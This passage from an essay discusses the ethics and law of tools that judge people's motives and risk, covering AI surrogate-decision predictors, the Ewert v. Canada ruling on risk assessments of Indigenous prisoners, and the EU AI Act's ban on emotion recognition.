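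A prediction could also pressure a family even when the patient has given permission. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the personalized predictor works well, relatives and clinicians might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it. Earp and colleagues want families to be free not to use it, unless the patient is known to have wanted it, and want people to remain responsible for the decision. Elena's daughters might still find it hard to choose the two-week trial after seeing a prediction that their mother would probably refuse it.

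How free the daughters should be to overrule the emails depends on why Elena chose her daughters, and the sentence in her medical record would be the same whatever her reason. She may trust their judgement more than her own, in which case they can reasonably overrule the emails. She may have assumed they knew what she wanted, in which case the emails should carry more weight. Or she may have chosen them because one was sitting beside her in the doctor's office and she didn't want to seem distrustful.

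The best way to find out is to ask Elena before the stroke. Two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest using a predictor to draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. Elena could have read the prediction about the ventilator, explained what she had meant in her emails, and written down how much her daughters could change. This would help only people who took part, and Earp and colleagues note that decades of effort to promote advance directives have had limited success.

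## Law on culturally untested assessments: Ewert v. Canada and the EU AI Act

In April 2000, Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner in Canada, complained about the psychological tests that the prison service was using on him. Researchers had developed the tests mostly with non-Indigenous people, and no one had shown that they worked for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken the law by failing to find out whether they did.

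The tests were scoring tools, not AI systems. An assessor rated a prisoner or recorded facts about him and added up the points. The tests still count as moral decision systems in the sense used here, because their scores informed decisions about people. The European Union's AI Act addresses a related problem by banning some systems outright.

### Ewert and the five tools

Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. The news outlet CKOM reports that he had a Métis mother and a British father, and that a white family in British Columbia adopted him as a baby. He strangled and sexually assaulted two women in 1984, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. By 2018 he had spent more than 30 years in medium- and maximum-security prisons.

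Ewert challenged five assessment tools. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide estimate the risk of violent reoffending. The Static-99 estimates the risk of sexual and violent reoffending, and the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender estimates the risk of sexual reoffending and helps staff plan treatment. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) measures psychopathy, and prisons also use it to predict reoffending. Officials considered results from some of these tools when they set his security level, refused him escorted trips outside prison and decided whether to recommend parole.

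The PCL-R comes closest to assessing motives. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* explains that the items fall into four groups: how he deals with people (such as lying and manipulation), his feelings (lack of remorse, callousness, shallow emotion, refusing responsibility), his way of life, and his antisocial behaviour, including juvenile delinquency.

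No one can observe remorse directly, so the assessor needs to know how a remorseful person would behave. Suppose a prisoner grew up among people who distrust apologies and expect a wrongdoer to make amends. He says little about guilt but sends most of his prison wages to his victim's family. An assessor who expects remorseful people to talk about their feelings may give him two points for lacking remorse. The Static-99 avoids this problem because it mostly counts facts such as age and previous offences, but the same fact may not indicate the same risk in every group.

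The total also needs a threshold. In North America, a score of 30 usually counts as psychopathy. European samples score lower on average, according to *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores*, and some Scandinavian researchers use 25 instead. Among the young violent offenders in the *Facets* study, 4.2 per cent counted as psychopaths with a threshold of 30 and 15.2 per cent with 25. The lower threshold makes sense if European assessors give fewer points for the same traits, but it mislabels some Europeans if they have less of those traits. The average scores can't show which explanation is right.

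### What the courts decided

At the trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people to some degree. He couldn't say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and unbiased, but the judge found her evidence of little help. He also found that the Correctional Service had known of the concern since 2000 and had done no research on it.

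The courts disagreed about what Ewert had to prove. A Canadian statute requires the Service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The Federal Court of Appeal held that Ewert had to show that the tools were likely to produce false results. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he only had to show that the Service had failed to take reasonable steps to check. The difference mattered in practice because a prisoner, unlike the Service, can't run a validation study.

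The government argued that the duty covered only record-keeping and defended the tools as more objective than a clinician's impressions. Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, replied that if the tools are useful because they are scientifically validated, the Service has all the more reason to make sure they are accurate. He also relied on a principle in the same statute that prison policies must respect cultural differences, and wrote that officials must stop assuming that treating all offenders the same way is fair. A tool that misjudges a group may endanger the public as well as prisoners, because it may underestimate risk.

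Ewert's constitutional claims failed. To show that the Service had arbitrarily deprived him of liberty, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk. A tool that predicts less well for one group still has some connection to that aim. For his equality claim, he had no evidence that the tools really overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. The lack of research that helped his statutory claim therefore left his constitutional claims unproven. *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, a legal commentary by Matychuk, similarly describes his positive evidence of bias as slim.

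Justices Rowe and Côté agreed with the majority about the constitution but dissented on the statute. In their view, the Service would breach its duty if it recorded a score in the 98th percentile as the 89th, but the duty did not extend to the validity of the test itself. They pointed out that a personality test's validity is a matter of degree, and asked how valid a test must be to count as accurate. They also asked how finely the Service would have to divide people, and whether it would need separate studies of Métis prisoners, of women, or of people who live on reserves.

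The majority could answer the first question fairly easily, since experts on both sides had treated accuracy as measurable. The second is harder, because a tool validated on Indigenous men in general could still misjudge Ewert, a Métis man who grew up in a white family. Hart had testified that people belong to a culture by identifying with it, and that they absorb other cultures to varying degrees. In the book chapter *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, Ewert criticizes the tools for assuming that prisoners are alike and for the "fallacy of division", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member.

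The Court issued only a declaration that the Service had breached its duty. It did not overturn any decision about Ewert. To keep using the tools, the Service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to adjust the tools or stop using them.

### Ranking people and estimating their risk

A tool can rank people well by risk and still give the wrong idea of how likely they are to reoffend. Suppose a tool gives prisoners either a low or a high score, and that 10 per cent of low scorers and 30 per cent of high scorers reoffend in the group its designers studied. In a second group, the figures are 5 and 15 per cent. High scorers are three times as likely to reoffend as low scorers in both groups, so the tool ranks people about equally well in each. But a parole board that applies the 30 per cent figure to a high scorer from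 the second group will think he is twice as likely to reoffend as he is.

Psychologists call the first quality discrimination and the second calibration. Lee, Hanson and Blais examined both in response to the ruling, in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*. They combined five Canadian samples of men convicted of sexual crimes, 653 of them Indigenous and 1,560 White. They then checked how well the Static-99R, a version of the Static-99 with revised points for age, predicted further sexual offences. In the table, the ranking figure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing would give 0.50.

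| | Indigenous men | White men | Published norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, 5 years | 0.61 | 0.70 | |
| Ranking, 10 years | 0.66 | 0.72 | |
| Estimated reoffending at a score of 2, 5 years | 10.2% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Estimated reoffending at a score of 2, 10 years | 11.9% | 9.7% | 19.2% |

The tool ranked White men by risk more accurately than Indigenous men. But over five years, the reoffending rate given by its norm was nearly right for Indigenous men and about double the actual rate for White men. A board that relied on the norm would have been too severe with White men, a different error from the one Ewert feared.

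In its summary of *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, Public Safety Canada concludes that the Static-99R showed no evidence of cultural bias and that its use with Indigenous men is justified. The study does not fully support this conclusion. Lee and colleagues define cultural bias as a systematic difference between ethnic groups in either discrimination or calibration, and the gap between 10.2 and 5.7 per cent was statistically significant. Over ten years the gap shrank and was no longer significant, but the ten-year norm overstated Indigenous men's risk (19.2 per cent against 11.9), a difference that only just missed significance.

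Individual items also worked differently for Indigenous and White men. The Static-99R adjusts a man's score for his age at release, but age had almost no relation to reoffending among Indigenous men. The age item's ranking figure was 0.51 for them, compared with 0.62 for White men. A young Indigenous man may therefore get extra points for his age, even though it reveals almost nothing about his risk.

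A related tool, the Static-2002R, did worse. Its five-year ranking figure was 0.56 for Indigenous men, not reliably better than guessing, and 0.69 for White men. Only 173 Indigenous men had the necessary data, so more research could change the result. Public Safety Canada advises against using the tool and says its norms overestimate Indigenous men's risk. But an estimated 16.4 per cent of Indigenous men with a score of 3 reoffended within five years, above the norm of 13.2 per cent, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

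The study can't answer Ewert's question about himself. It groups First Nations, Métis and Inuit men together, and all the men had already been classed as high in risk or need. One of its three researchers, Hanson, helped create both tools, although none of the three receives royalties. The researchers also counted reoffending mainly from charges and convictions, and cite evidence that police are more likely to arrest Indigenous people. If so, a tool could look accurate partly because it predicts whom the police will arrest.

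Research on other tools has produced similar findings. A government review, *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment*, found that the main tools predict reoffending by Indigenous offenders, but less accurately than for others. It recommended that prisons keep using validated tools while researchers look for the reasons for the difference. A study of a general risk tool, *The Predictive Validity of the LS/CMI With Aboriginal Offenders in Canada*, compared 1,692 Aboriginal offenders with 24,758 others and found that the Aboriginal offenders scored considerably higher and reoffended more. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (Giguère, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) examined the same tool and another in Quebec's prisons. It tested individual items as well as totals, which matters because the biases of two items can cancel out in a total.

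Research has also supported the PCL-R's structure and predictions, according to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*, a study of a treatment programme that included Indigenous men. But successful prediction doesn't show that assessors read remorse correctly. Several items concern a man's record, such as juvenile delinquency and breaches of conditional release, and these could predict reoffending even if the remorse scores were worthless. The label itself also harms a prisoner whom assessors wrongly call callous. The trial judge thought being labelled a psychopath affected Ewert's security of the person, a question the Supreme Court left open.

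### What the Correctional Service changed

Before the ruling, the Service had studied some other tools and stopped using them with Indigenous prisoners, so it knew how to do this kind of research. Indigenous Watchdog reproduces later recommendations that the Service should, in 2019–20, publicly explain how it would respond to the ruling, take Indigenous people's social history into account when assessing risk, and hire outside experts to test every tool it uses with Indigenous offenders.

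The public record up to 2026 contains much more about the tools than about the Service. The studies above don't establish that the Service has completed the research the Court required on all five tools, or that it has changed how it uses them. Hill and Wolfe, two lawyers who represented Aboriginal Legal Services in the case, argue in their article *Ewert v. Canada* that the prison system is so opaque that outsiders see such decision-making only through lawsuits like Ewert's. This opacity makes a duty to validate the tools hard to enforce. A prisoner may not know which tool produced his score, let alone whether anyone has tested it on people like him.

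### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data about their body or behaviour, such as facial expressions or tone of voice. The Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

EU lawmakers gave their reasons in *Recital 44* of the Act. They seriously doubted the science behind emotion recognition, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't always express them in the same way. These three kinds of variation correspond closely to cultural, social and personal context. The lawmakers also thought the systems were intrusive and likely to discriminate, and they worried about the power that employers and schools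 have over people.

The recital mentions intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside the ban. A camera that labels an employee resentful would then be illegal, while one that predicts he intends to resign would not. This distinction is hard to defend scientifically, because a face is probably no better a guide to what someone intends than to what he feels. It is also unclear which motives the ban covers, since resentment is an emotion that can be a motive, while duty is a motive but not obviously an emotion.

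Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover is still "high-risk", which brings duties to test and document the system. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including emotion recognition, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

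The Commission published guidelines on the Act's bans in February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, and the bans it discusses bind both the companies that provide a system and those that use it. Some cases depend on small technical differences. According to AgentScout (2026), a less authoritative guide, the ban covers software that infers stress from how an employee types but not software that analyses only her words.

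### Motives read from text

Under the Act, an emotion recognition system must use biometric data. Words in an email aren't biometric data, so a language model that rates a whistleblower's malice from his written complaint doesn't qualify, even in a workplace.

| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Camera that infers employees' anger | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Camera that infers employees' intentions | Apparently not banned, but high-risk |
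| Camera that infers shoppers' anger | Not banned, but high-risk |
| Software that infers an employee's motives from her emails | Not emotion recognition, but high-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate her |

The doubts in the recital also apply to text. People in different places express anger, duty and loyalty differently in writing, so a reader can misjudge them, as observers misjudged the Katrina survivors.

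Other rules could still apply. The Act lists uses that make a system high-risk whatever data it takes in, including hiring, evaluating workers, marking students and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. Providers of these systems will have to use suitably representative data and take account of the setting in which people will use them. This is close to what the Canadian judges required after a prisoner sued, except that providers must do the work before they sell the system. A newspaper's use of a model to judge a source's motives would probably fall outside the list.

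The Act also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. An AI version of the PCL-R might break this rule if it used only the items about feelings and manner, but probably wouldn't if it also counted previous convictions, because it would no longer rely solely on personality.

Outside the AI Act, EU data protection law requires organizations to keep personal data accurate. A rating of a named employee's malice is personal data, so she could challenge it as inaccurate. Her employer might reply that a rating is an opinion and can't be accurate or inaccurate, much as the Canadian dissenters argued about test scores. Discrimination law could help if someone showed that the software treated members of an ethnic group worse, but Ewert's equality claim failed for lack of such evidence.

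### Proof of validity or prohibition

Requiring proof allows tools that work to stay in use. If Canadian prisons stopped scoring risk, staff would still decide whom to release, and Lee and colleagues cite several reviews in which structured tools predicted reoffending better than unstructured judgement. Research also uncovers errors that neither side suspected. For example, the norms of the Static-99R might be too harsh on White men, which no one in Ewert's case had claimed.

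Proof is slow, though, and the delay harms prisoners. The Service kept using the tools throughout Ewert's 18 years of complaints. Small groups may never supply enough data for a convincing study, as the results for the Static-2002R suggest. Someone also has to decide how accurate the tools must be, which is partly a moral question because it depends on how many people a society will wrongly keep in prison to prevent one crime.

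A ban protects people immediately, without requiring them to prove harm. It suits relationships in which people can't realistically refuse, such as employment. An employee may not want her boss to monitor her feelings, even if a camera can read them accurately. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* bases the case for the ban on workers' rights to data protection and to health and safety as well as on weak science, so better validation would answer only the scientific objection.

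But a ban covers only what its definitions include. An employer who can't use a camera can buy software that analyzes emails, or ask a manager to watch people's faces, though the manager may be less accurate. A ban also rules out systems that might have proved accurate and useful, which is presumably why the EU made exceptions for medicine and safety.

The trial judge in Ewert's case intended to forbid the Service to use the tools on Indigenous prisoners until it had shown that they were reliable. The Supreme Court did not restore his order, but his approach would have made the Service bear the consequences of any delay. It seems workable for tools that predict reoffending, because researchers can wait five years and count new convictions, although these are an imperfect measure.

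Requiring proof of accuracy before use would work very differently for a system that infers motives. Good evidence of a whistleblower's spite or a prisoner's remorse seldom turns up later, and people from their own communities may misjudge their motives too. An employer would probably never be able to prove that such a system infers motives correctly, so the requirement would come close to a ban.
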